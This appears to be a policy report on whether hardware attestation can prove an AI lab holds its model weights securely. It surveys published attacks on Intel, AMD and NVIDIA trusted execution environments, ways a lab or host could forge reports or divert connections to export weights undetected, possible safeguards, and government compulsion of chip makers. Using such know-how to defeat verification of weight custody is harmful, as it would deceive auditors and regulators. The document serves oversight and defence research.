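Stern (2026), in slides for a National Cryptologic Foundation conference, recommends that all new hardware should at least be upgradable to quantum-resistant cryptography, and expects this to require a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust. Under Stern's timetable for an organisation's own certificates, the organisation sets up a new root in the first year, issues new credentials to all new devices in the second, starts retiring equipment that can't be upgraded in the third, and considers turning off the old root only after that.

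Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But they can't change the permanent code in V's chips, so either lab could meet its deadline and still depend on V's old signatures for attestation.

V does have a commercial reason to hurry. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that the deadline for the whole federal government has moved from 2035 to 2030.

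V would also have to choose a replacement that it could use for years. The NSA already approves hash-based signature schemes for firmware, but each private key in these schemes can produce only a limited number of signatures. V signs new firmware infrequently enough that this limit is fine, but it would be awkward for a chip that signs reports all day.

V might prefer ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, for reports. In separate research published that week, Anthropic found no practical way to break ML-DSA but, as Otto reports, said it was "somewhat less confident" in its mathematics over the long run. That is a good reason to build chips that can change signature schemes later, instead of fixing one in the hardware.

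### Whether a maker has ever forged a report

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a chip maker forging an attestation report. The failures described above were mistakes. Outsiders found several of them, but that doesn't show they would also find a forgery. A flaw like AMD's is in every processor of the affected type, so any researcher can buy one and study it for years, whereas a forged report might exist only in L's files and A's.

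Makers have also had little reason to forge an attestation, because very few outside checkers have used attestation to police a lab. Their clean record is therefore weak evidence of what V would do if L or a government asked for a forgery.

Let *q* be the chance, before A considers the record, that a given maker has forged at least one report, and let *d* be the chance that such a forgery would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the chance that the maker has forged a report is

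q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose *q* is 10%. The clean record lowers A's estimate to about 5.3% if half of all forgeries would have been discovered, but only to about 9.5% if one in twenty would have been.

The value of *d* is probably low for a maker that kept device secrets and somewhat higher for one that published false reference values. A can raise *d* for future forgeries by keeping every report, certificate and reference file it receives, so that a researcher or whistleblower who learns something years later can check it against those records.

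## What the party holding the machine could falsify

Whoever operates the machine can produce false reports without the chip maker's help. University researchers did this on Intel and AMD servers between October 2025 and November 2026. Some of their attacks need a person with tools at the machine, while others need only control of software and firmware that the host already runs. The false reports carried signatures from genuine keys, so A could not have detected them by checking certificates.

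### A stolen signing key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they disclosed in October 2025. It uses an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module, to record the traffic between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

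The interposer sees only ciphertext, but the encryption is deterministic, so the ciphertext depends on just three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An observer can learn to recognise values without decrypting them, and Chuang and colleagues used this to work out secret keys while software was using them. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. Moving away from that older design allowed Intel to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

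The attack's results depended on the chip maker. On a fully updated server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, the team extracted the chip's certification key, which is used to certify the key that signs reports. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents, on any computer. One of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

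On an AMD Zen 5 server, the team extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's "ciphertext hiding", which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, was on, but it doesn't stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. This shows that a host could steal secrets such as the weights' decryption key, but it doesn't show that a host could forge an AMD report. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying it obtained attestation keys "in some cases", and the cases it documents are Intel's.

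Without breaking NVIDIA's GPU, the team presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. They passed both checks while running GPU workloads with no protection. A GPU's report is therefore worth little to A if the host can forge the processor's.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement covering fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, new microcode can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors.

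### A false measurement from a genuine chip

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper interposer that changes what the memory contains. The parts cost $159 per device when the team built ten, not counting labour or research. The attacker must control the host's software and visit the machine once, for a few minutes, to install the device. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

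DDRop exploits a lack of freshness, meaning the processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but can't verify that the data is the latest version. The interposer discards selected writes, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were current.

On Intel TDX, this let the team forge a report. They started their own virtual machine, replaced its launch measurement with that of approved software, and requested a report. Intel's trusted firmware produced a valid report containing the false measurement. L could use this to run a program that exports the weights while A saw the measurement of a program that doesn't.

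The team also switched someone else's protected virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original state. The victim's attestation status didn't change. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. If attempts are independent and a failed one does no damage, the chance of success within *n* attempts is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is about 97% for five attempts.

TDX has an optional, stronger mode called cryptographic integrity. It blocks the attack on someone else's virtual machine but not the forged measurement, which the attacker produces by tampering with its own virtual machine. The mode therefore helps L, as C's customer, more than it helps A.

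DDRop also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, but the forged reports were on Intel TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, since TEE.fail only read data. The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing. DDRop is also a physical attack, so both companies' exclusions seem to cover it.

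The two attacks differ in what an inspector could find. With TEE.fail, the host can remove the interposer once it has the key, and a later search of the server would find nothing. With DDRop, the false report comes from a real chip that would respond correctly to an inspector's nonce. But removing the device presumably requires shutting down the server, which would end the virtual machine with the false measurement. An inspector who could open the server while A was relying on its reports would therefore have a good chance of finding the device.

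### Attacks that need no tools

AMD's server processors contain a small security processor, which runs firmware signed by AMD. It sets up the memory protections when the machine starts, and later signs the attestation reports. It fills in a table that records the owner of each page of memory and what that owner may do with it.

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde at ETH Zurich, shows that the host can sabotage this step. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard's start-up firmware, but doesn't need physical access or special equipment. A malicious UEFI can misdirect the security processor's writes so that the table never gets its proper contents, and start-up still finishes without an error. The host can then turn on debugging for a protected virtual machine or forge its attestation report.

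Tom's Hardware reports that the attack, which became public in April 2026, worked every time on AMD's EPYC server platforms. Schlüter and colleagues had told AMD in August 2025. AMD acknowledged the flaw, planned to list it as CVE-2025-54510, and has since issued a fix.

There is no matching result for Intel, but that is little evidence that Intel is safer. Schlüter and colleagues initially considered both companies, then dropped Intel because its method of checking the same settings is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD had published enough code and documentation for them to study.

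*Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, gets a similar result through a separate flaw. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the UEFI and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. This is hardly an obstacle on an AI server, which has many GPUs that the host may already control. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team could read and write a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

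An attack that failed 0.3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 1,000 times in a row (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so Mior is very reliable on the one chip the team used, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but couldn't test them.

In a separate test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December and to release fixes for embedded chips later.

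Researchers have repeatedly found flaws of this kind. *RMPocalypse* corrupted the same table in October 2025, with a 100% success rate, and also bypassed attestation. *Staleus* (2026) gives a malicious hypervisor read and write access inside a fully attested virtual machine by making the security processor and the main cores read different versions of the same memory. Mior worked on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix. AMD can repair each flaw, but A should expect researchers to find more, and cannot know which ones a host has already found.

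A host that only wants to steal weights may not need a forged report. Skyfall, an attack made public in the same week as Mior, requires only control of the hypervisor and reads data that the processor fails to clean up. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, though they had altered the machine to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could use an existing technique to get the timing right.

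### Where the makers draw the line

AMD asks users of SEV-SNP to trust its hardware, its microcode, the security processor's firmware and the software image inside the virtual machine. It tells them not to trust the hypervisor or the UEFI. Fabricked and Mior attack from those components, so they break something AMD said it would protect, and AMD has accepted that it must fix the flaws they exploit. TEE.fail is a physical attack, which AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP puts out of scope, so it doesn't break a promise AMD made.

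The exclusion is defensible on engineering grounds. A memory bus is a set of exposed wires, and Chuang and colleagues say it will take more research to protect a terabyte of memory without deterministic encryption. Chip makers also designed server TEEs for data centres, where they expected the operator to provide locks and guards.

But cloud companies' customers often buy confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud company, which has physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues raise this objection, and it is why ANSSI advises users who distrust their host to find another one.

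Because of the exclusion, A can take any report as true only if nobody has tampered with the machine, a condition the report does not state. V's signature gives no evidence about tampering, so A has to get that evidence from somebody else.

### The right software on the wrong machine

A also needs to know which machine it is talking to. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, is the usual way to encrypt a connection. "Attested TLS" adds an attestation report so a client can check that a genuine TEE is at the other end. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that an attacker can silently divert such a connection to a different machine.

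SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None stopped a client from verifying a legitimate server and then encrypting its data to a malicious one. The weakness affected products including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-33697, was rated high severity.

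*TEE Anchor* (2026) separates two problems. One is the relay, in which an attacker passes on a good machine's report while keeping the connection for itself. Engineers can probably fix this. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a design, tested on a server with a Hygon processor, that ties the attestation to data that exists only for the current connection. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), an unfinished draft for the IETF, the internet's standards body, also treats how to tie the attestation to the connection as one of the key decisions.

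In a diversion attack, two machines run identical software in genuine TEEs, and the attacker steers the client's connection to the wrong one. Stronger cryptographic binding between the report and the connection doesn't prevent this, because the second machine's report is correct. The measurement is the same whether the software runs in a guarded data centre or a garage. AMD's reports contain a chip identifier, but it only helps if whoever checks the report has a reliable list of where each chip is.

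*TEE Anchor* argues that a diversion is dangerous only when it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack. This was reassuring when people thought such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. But the cost of an attack has fallen to under $1,000, and now to $159, and almost any unguarded room is enough to carry one out. If a key service sent the weights' decryption key to a machine in such a room, whoever was there could extract the weights even though the report was accurate when it arrived.

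### When the lab is the host

When L's weights are on C's machines, L has its own reasons to fear C. If somebody at C used DDRop to copy the weights, L's claim would be false, but its reports would still pass, and neither L nor A would learn of the copying from the attestation.

This arrangement at least separates L, the party that A suspects, from the machine. L can't install an interposer in C's building or replace C's firmware, so it would need an accomplice at C for any of these attacks. A dishonest L that runs its own data centre could carry them out itself, because it controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, employs the technicians, and can keep visitors out.

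Chuang and colleagues advise that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud". If L is its own cloud provider, A would have to trust L, and attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Some blockchain projects are already in A's position. They let anyone contribute a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, and the owners can profit by cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed how a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, an Ethereum project that uses TDX, could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without being detected. On Secret Network, they extracted a private key from one machine's TEE, which gave them the network's master key. They didn't need a forged report or the key that signs reports.

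L's simplest deception would be to keep a spare copy of the weights on an ordinary disk, which doesn't take an interposer. These attacks matter most to A if L can no longer keep such a copy. Suppose L finished training inside a TEE, and the only decryption key is in a key service that also runs in a TEE and releases the key only to approved software. This setup is meant to stop anyone at L from getting a readable copy. A few employees with access to one server could still get one if they managed, just once, to start a virtual machine that exports the weights, give it the approved program's measurement, and receive the key.

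The cost of the attack would not stop the party holding the machine, but they would need the skill to carry it out and the ability to keep it secret. Skill is becoming less of a barrier because the DDRop team has released its board designs, firmware and attack code. A plan that involves a technician and a firmware engineer is easier to hide than one that also involves people at V or C, but the technician or the engineer could still report it.

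### Which safeguards would stop which attacks

A can ask for several safeguards at the machine, but none of them deals with every attack.

| Safeguard | TEE.fail | DDRop | Fabricked and Mior | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates | No | No | Yes, once the host installs them | No |
| Evidence of location, or a list of approved chips | Only against keys stolen from machines elsewhere | No | No | Yes |
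| Seals on the server | Yes, if they are in place before the attack | Yes, if they are in place before the attack | No | No |
| Cameras | Yes, while they cover the machine | Yes, while they cover the machine | No | No |
| Occasional inspections | Rarely | Yes, if the inspector opens the server | Perhaps, if the inspector checks the UEFI | Partly, by recording which chips are on site |

A can refuse reports from machines without AMD's repairs. This should work because AMD's attestation key depends on the firmware version, and neither Fabricked nor Mior appears to give the host that key. But the host decides when to install updates, so A should set a deadline. Mior also became public before AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware, so even a willing host would have had to wait for the complete repair.

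New hardware may eventually help against physical attacks. Amir (November 2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD was building protection into the back of the silicon. The report appears to concern AMD's programmable Versal chips, not its EPYC server processors. Even on EPYC, the protection might not stop TEE.fail or DDRop, since both attack the connection to the memory modules, which is outside the chip.

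After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking that machines were in recognised data centres, or accepting only specific processors they knew to be in safe places. Either check would stop someone from buying a server, extracting its key at home and using it to pose as a machine in C's data centre. *TEE Anchor* does something similar by proving which organisation a machine belongs to.

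All of these assume that the organisation at the approved location is honest. If L, the party A is checking, owns the data centre, proof that the machine is there is also proof that L holds it. A would still want this evidence, because sealing a server is useless if the reports can come from another one.

Tamper-evident seals would show A whether anybody had opened a server since A's last visit. They have to cover the memory modules, and A's own staff should apply them after looking inside, because somebody could have planted an interposer during delivery.

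L might also have extracted a key before the seals went on. A can require a firmware update after sealing, which replaces the key, but this wouldn't help if L also knew the secret stored in the chip's fuses.

Maintenance is the awkward part. When a memory module fails, a technician has to break the seal to replace it. L could leave the server off until A's staff arrived, or let the technician work under a camera and have A reseal it later. With many servers, even rare lapses add up. If each of 1,000 servers has a 0.1% chance of an unrecorded opening, the chance of at least one is

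1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Every server that can receive the key to the weights needs the same protection, since an attacker can choose the least protected one. L could reduce the work by letting fewer machines receive the key.

**Cameras and inspections.** According to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. If an inspector spent eight hours on site at a random time each month, a 15-minute attack at another random time would overlap with the visit only about 1% of the time. L could avoid any overlap by waiting for the inspector to leave. Continuous recording is much more useful against such a short attack.

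The cameras should belong to A or to someone A trusts, and they should sign their footage so that L can't substitute an old recording. They could film the rack doors without showing anyone's screen, which may make L more willing to accept them. A would only need to watch the footage from periods when a seal broke or a machine went offline.

Installing an interposer presumably requires turning the server off, so unexplained shutdowns are worth checking even without cameras. A could have each machine answer a nonce every few minutes and ask about any gaps. Most gaps would have innocent causes, so this is weak evidence, but collecting it takes almost no effort.

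Inspections are better for things that cameras can't see. If the server's design allows it, an inspector can open it while it is running to look for a device like DDRop's, and can compare chip identifiers with A's list. The inspector could also copy the UEFI from the motherboard with independent equipment and compare it with the server maker's version. This check would be worthwhile because the UEFI is outside AMD's trusted base and nothing in the machine verifies it. When Schlüter and colleagues installed a modified version, SEV-SNP started normally. L could restore the original before an announced visit, so A would need to arrive unannounced or keep the firmware chip sealed too.

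If L insists on using its own building, A can ask for the servers to be kept in a cage that needs two keys, one held by an independent custodian, so that L's technicians could open it only when the custodian was present. This would make TEE.fail and DDRop much harder to carry out secretly, but it would slow repairs, and L would have to pay for somebody to be available day and night. It would not prevent Fabricked or Mior, because L could still change the firmware and hypervisor from outside the cage.

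## What a government could compel

A server cage with two keys keeps L's technicians out, but both keyholders would have to open it for officials with a warrant. Similarly, V and C can each turn down a bribe from L but can't simply ignore their own governments. According to ANSSI, confidential computing does not protect against attackers who can coerce suppliers, so A has to judge this risk without relying on the hardware.

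A government has five levers, which reach different parties and affect A's evidence in different ways.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | What could happen to A's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An order to sign or change software | V for firmware and certificates, C for the start-up code it supplies, L for its own programs | A false measurement, a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, or an approved program that exports the weights |
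| An order to give access to machines or data | C and L for servers, files and keys, V for any copies of chips' secrets | Reports signed with a copied key, or accurate reports that say nothing about a copy the government took |
| A secrecy order | Whoever received one of the orders above | Nothing false in itself, but nobody warns A |
| A law dictating chip design | V, and everyone who buys its chips | Genuine reports from chips with a built-in way around the protection |
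| Ownership or informal pressure | V, C or L | Any of the above, without a written order that somebody could challenge |

### Orders to sign software

The best-known dispute over an order to sign software began after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, when the FBI wanted to read an attacker's locked iPhone. The phone accepted only software that Apple had signed. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help by producing a signed version of its software without the usual limits on guessing the passcode. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple argued that the Act did not allow a court to make a company break its own security.

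No higher court settled the question. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because somebody outside Apple had offered a way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. Meanwhile, a judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request about another iPhone, and the government dropped its appeal after someone supplied the passcode. A therefore can't be sure whether an American court would issue a signing order to V.

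Technically, V could comply quite easily. The FBI wanted software tied to the identifier of a single phone. V could likewise sign one firmware file for one server, or one certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, without affecting any other customer's machine.

The government would have a harder legal argument to make than it did against Apple. San Bernardino County owned the phone and had agreed to the search, and Apple's software would not have deceived anybody. A forged report would be a false statement from V to A, who might be a regulator and would not be suspected of anything. A judge willing to order help with a search might well refuse to order a forged report. An order for firmware that secretly leaks the weights would be closer to the FBI's request, because its purpose would be to obtain data. It would still mislead A, because the reports would still describe approved firmware.

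### Orders to give access

British law deals with this kind of demand more explicitly. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to be able to hand over data when a warrant arrives. The notice can cover the removal of encryption that the company applied itself. It applies to postal operators and to telecommunications operators, which the law defines broadly, so C seems a likelier recipient than a company that only makes chips.

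Apple received such a notice over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' own devices. Apple never holds these keys, so it can't read the accounts even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature for British users, apparently to comply with the notice.

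A key service inside a TEE puts L in a similar position to Apple's. If nobody at L can release the key, L can't obey an order to hand it over, and the government would have to order L to change the system. A might notice the change. If L moved the key to a service that its staff controlled, A would see a new measurement or stop receiving reports from the old service. A's evidence would be accurate, though A might not know why L had made the change. A would not see these signs if the government ordered V to sign something.

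Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, set out what has happened in the dispute since then in their judgment of 19 November. Apple brought a legal challenge in early 2025. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple started a second in July 2026. Privacy International and three other claimants are also challenging the use of these powers in a parallel case, which Privacy International describes in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

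The judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice but have not yet decided whether it was lawful. The hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice only requires Apple to keep the ability to help the police and intelligence agencies, and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems.

In the United States, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The government can issue directives that compel American service providers to supply all the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed for the collection and to protect its secrecy. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to cover more companies with access to equipment that stores or carries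 communications, which could include data centre operators.

This power is poorly suited to taking weights from an American lab, because the target has to be a foreigner outside the United States. The risk is greater if L is a foreign lab and C is American. C might have to help the government copy messages between L's staff, and possibly the files they send. If L had encrypted the weights first, C could supply only ciphertext. It isn't publicly settled whether "assistance" could include tampering with a server to get the key.

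Section 702 has expired, but *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Democrats had opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported in June 2026. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to renew the authority through the annual defence bill. C should therefore still expect directives, and A should not treat the expiry as protection.

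**China's National Intelligence Law**, in force since 2017, is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for such help. As written, the law could apply to a Chinese V, C or L, and its wording does not distinguish between handing over a file and signing false firmware.

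Chinese officials have said that the law doesn't oblige companies to install backdoors, and the law also requires intelligence work to be lawful and respect people's rights. But there is no well-known case of a Chinese company contesting a request in open court, so a foreign checker has almost no way to test the officials' reading and would be prudent to assume that a Chinese company could not refuse. The lack of published abuses is little reassurance, because the duty of secrecy could keep abuses from becoming public.

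### Secrecy orders

A company that receives a British notice may not reveal the notice's existence without the government's permission. The Home Office at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal claim secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025 and named the parties, but the government still would not confirm or deny that the notice existed. It argued that confirmation would damage national security, and lost that argument only in the November 2026 judgment.

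The government also controlled whom Apple could tell. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, about Apple's request to discuss its challenge. According to the letter, Britain let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but barred it from giving Congress further detail. If A were a congressional investigator, part of its government might therefore know about an order that A was not allowed to hear about.

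Some companies respond to this problem by publishing a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order, and stopping if they receive one. A could ask V for such a statement about its signing keys. Forbidding V to speak is a smaller step for a government than forcing V to repeat something false, so V might be able to use a canary even when it could not warn A directly. Canaries are less useful in countries whose laws may treat the missing statement as a forbidden disclosure. A would also struggle to tell whether a canary disappeared because of a secret order or because V's lawyers had become cautious.

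A secrecy order can defeat a weight-custody claim without any false evidence. Suppose the government takes a copy of the weights from L and forbids L to mention it. Every attestation report remains accurate, and L only has to keep supplying them.

### Laws that dictate chip design

China raised the possibility of state control over American chips on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. In the translation by Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and claimed that unnamed American experts had called NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies mature. The lawmakers' proposal is not evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

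An NVIDIA spokesperson told Fortune (2025) in a statement that the company's chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. NVIDIA's later post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that any such feature would be a gift to hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but kept a way in for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and its existence reduced users' confidence. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compared the post with Apple's resistance to the FBI, though Apple was resisting a court order and NVIDIA was arguing against a proposal.

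Even if the denial is completely true, A still has the problem of the root key, because V could certify a chip that doesn't exist without putting a backdoor in any real one. The denial also covers only chips V has already sold, so A can't infer from it what V would do under a future order.

The Chip Security Act, the proposal that worried China, is close to becoming law. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location, which its supporters hope will stop smuggling to China. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico calling his endorsement significant.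 The text was expected within days, and neither the defence bill nor the Act was yet law.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 leaves many details undecided. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count. The Commerce Department would choose among roughly four options and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It could require only techniques that were feasible when the Act became law, which seems to rule out waiting for a new chip design.

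The options would affect the firmware differently. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company statements (which the bill's supporters also call attestations, though no chip signs them) and "pings" from the GPU. Inspections and statements need no change to the firmware. The reply to a ping has to come quickly and from the right GPU, but the chip could sign it with the attestation key it already has.

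NVIDIA has built something like this. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes optional software that estimates a GPU's location from the GPU's exchanges with NVIDIA's servers. The software starts with Blackwell because that generation has better attestation features. NVIDIA says that customers install the software themselves and that the part on their machines will be open source. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's engineers had told him privately that they could do it.

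None of this requires a chip to shut down on command, reveal what is in its memory or misreport its software. The bill also covers only chips that go abroad, so it wouldn't apply to an American lab using chips at home. If the Commerce Department required firmware to send the pings, the TCB would contain more code for A to review, and V might have to update that code on the government's schedule. The location data would give agencies another reason to send V an access order.

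A could benefit from the Act too. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing export controls. A government that enforces its own rules with signed replies from NVIDIA's chips has a reason to keep others from getting NVIDIA's keys, because any official or contractor who could use the keys to forge a report might also sell a forged location to a smuggler.

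### Ownership and pressure

The US government owns part of Intel, one of the chip makers whose root keys A may have to accept. In August 2025, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake. The money came from $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, which supports American chip making, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the Defense Department.

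On paper, the stake gives the government almost no control. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. These terms don't let an official ask Intel for a signature. If a forgery became public, the government would bear about a tenth of any fall in Intel's value, so the stake gives it a slight extra reason not to order one.

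The way the government got the stake is more worrying. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents first reported by WIRED. Earlier that month, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign. A Commerce Department lawyer then warned Intel's finance chief against "thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, the lawyer accepted that they could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. The board found the original terms unattractive, according to the minutes, but approved a deal two days later.

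A shareholder is suing, alleging that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. Whoever is right, the pressure came before the government owned any shares, so A wouldn't be much safer with a maker that has no government shareholder.

Governments can also pressure labs. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* reports that the Pentagon moved in early 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the lab pushed for some limits on military use of its technology. That dispute was about how the government could use the models, not where Anthropic kept the weights, but it shows that a government can threaten a lab's business without ordering it to do anything specific.

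Such pressure is hard for outsiders to follow. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 deals in which the Trump administration had acquired shares or something similar, and found that none appeared in a budget document or had a watchdog. Chip makers in other countries have state investors too. State-backed companies are among the largest shareholders of Hygon, a Chinese maker of server processors with TEEs.

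Secret ownership has compromised security hardware before. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The agencies had the company weaken many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Journalists revealed the full history only in 2020. Crypto AG's customers had chosen a supplier in a neutral country, and a treaty inspector looking for a root of trust outside the rival powers might do the same.

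### When a government would need a false report

A government with all these powers still needs a reason to use them against A. Three motives seem plausible, and the government would act quite differently under each.

A government might want to steal the weights. If L is under its authority, it can order L to hand them over and doesn't need a forgery. If L is abroad but uses a domestic C and a domestic V, the government could order C to supply the encrypted weights and V to certify a false machine. That machine's report might cause L's key service to release the decryption key. The forged report would go to L's software, and A might never see it. L can make this harder by accepting only specific chips it has already registered, or by keeping the key service off the open network.

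A government might instead want to hide a copy it already has. For example, its army might run L's model on a military site while a treaty requires L to declare every copy. The government would only need L to stay silent. A better root of trust would not expose the undeclared machine, because no report describes it.

The third motive is to vouch for a national champion that can't honestly pass the audit. A forgery is useful here because the aim is to deceive A. L could perhaps produce one alone if it held the machines, using the attacks on processors and memory described earlier. V's help would spare L the technical work, and the forgery would survive an inspection that searched the server for extra devices.

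### How the risk depends on who is checking

Suppose that L, V and C are all American, and compare three possible checkers.

If A is an American regulator, a compelled forgery would require one part of the government to deceive another. That is possible, since intelligence agencies often keep secrets from civilian officials, but the White House could protect a favoured lab more easily by pressuring the regulator to accept weak evidence or drop the audit. A domestic regulator should worry more about orders from foreign governments to a C with data centres abroad, or to a supplier in V's supply chain.

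An allied government is in a weaker position. It shares many interests with the United States and can complain through diplomatic channels, but it can't summon V's staff or read a secret American order. Apple's case, in which the United States objected to a British order, gives some idea of how much such complaints achieve. American officials objected strongly and announced that Britain had backed down, yet Britain reportedly issued another order within weeks. The *Financial Times* also reported that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. An ally can probably rely on American roots for ordinary audits, where a forgery would gain the United States little and could damage the alliance, but it should ask for more if the audit affects its own security.

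A rival government would be relying on three companies that all answer to the state it is trying to check. That state might have both the power to order a forgery and a strong reason to do so. China's suspicion of the H20 didn't depend on a public demonstration of a backdoor, and a Chinese inspector would be very unlikely to accept an NVIDIA signature as proof about an American lab. An American inspector would be just as skeptical of a Huawei signature about a Chinese lab. Roots of trust in several countries would help only if each one could detect a lie by the others. A rival may also exaggerate its doubts to gain access to V's designs or to promote its own chip makers, so V can't expect technical evidence alone to satisfy it.

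### Courts, leaks and easier routes

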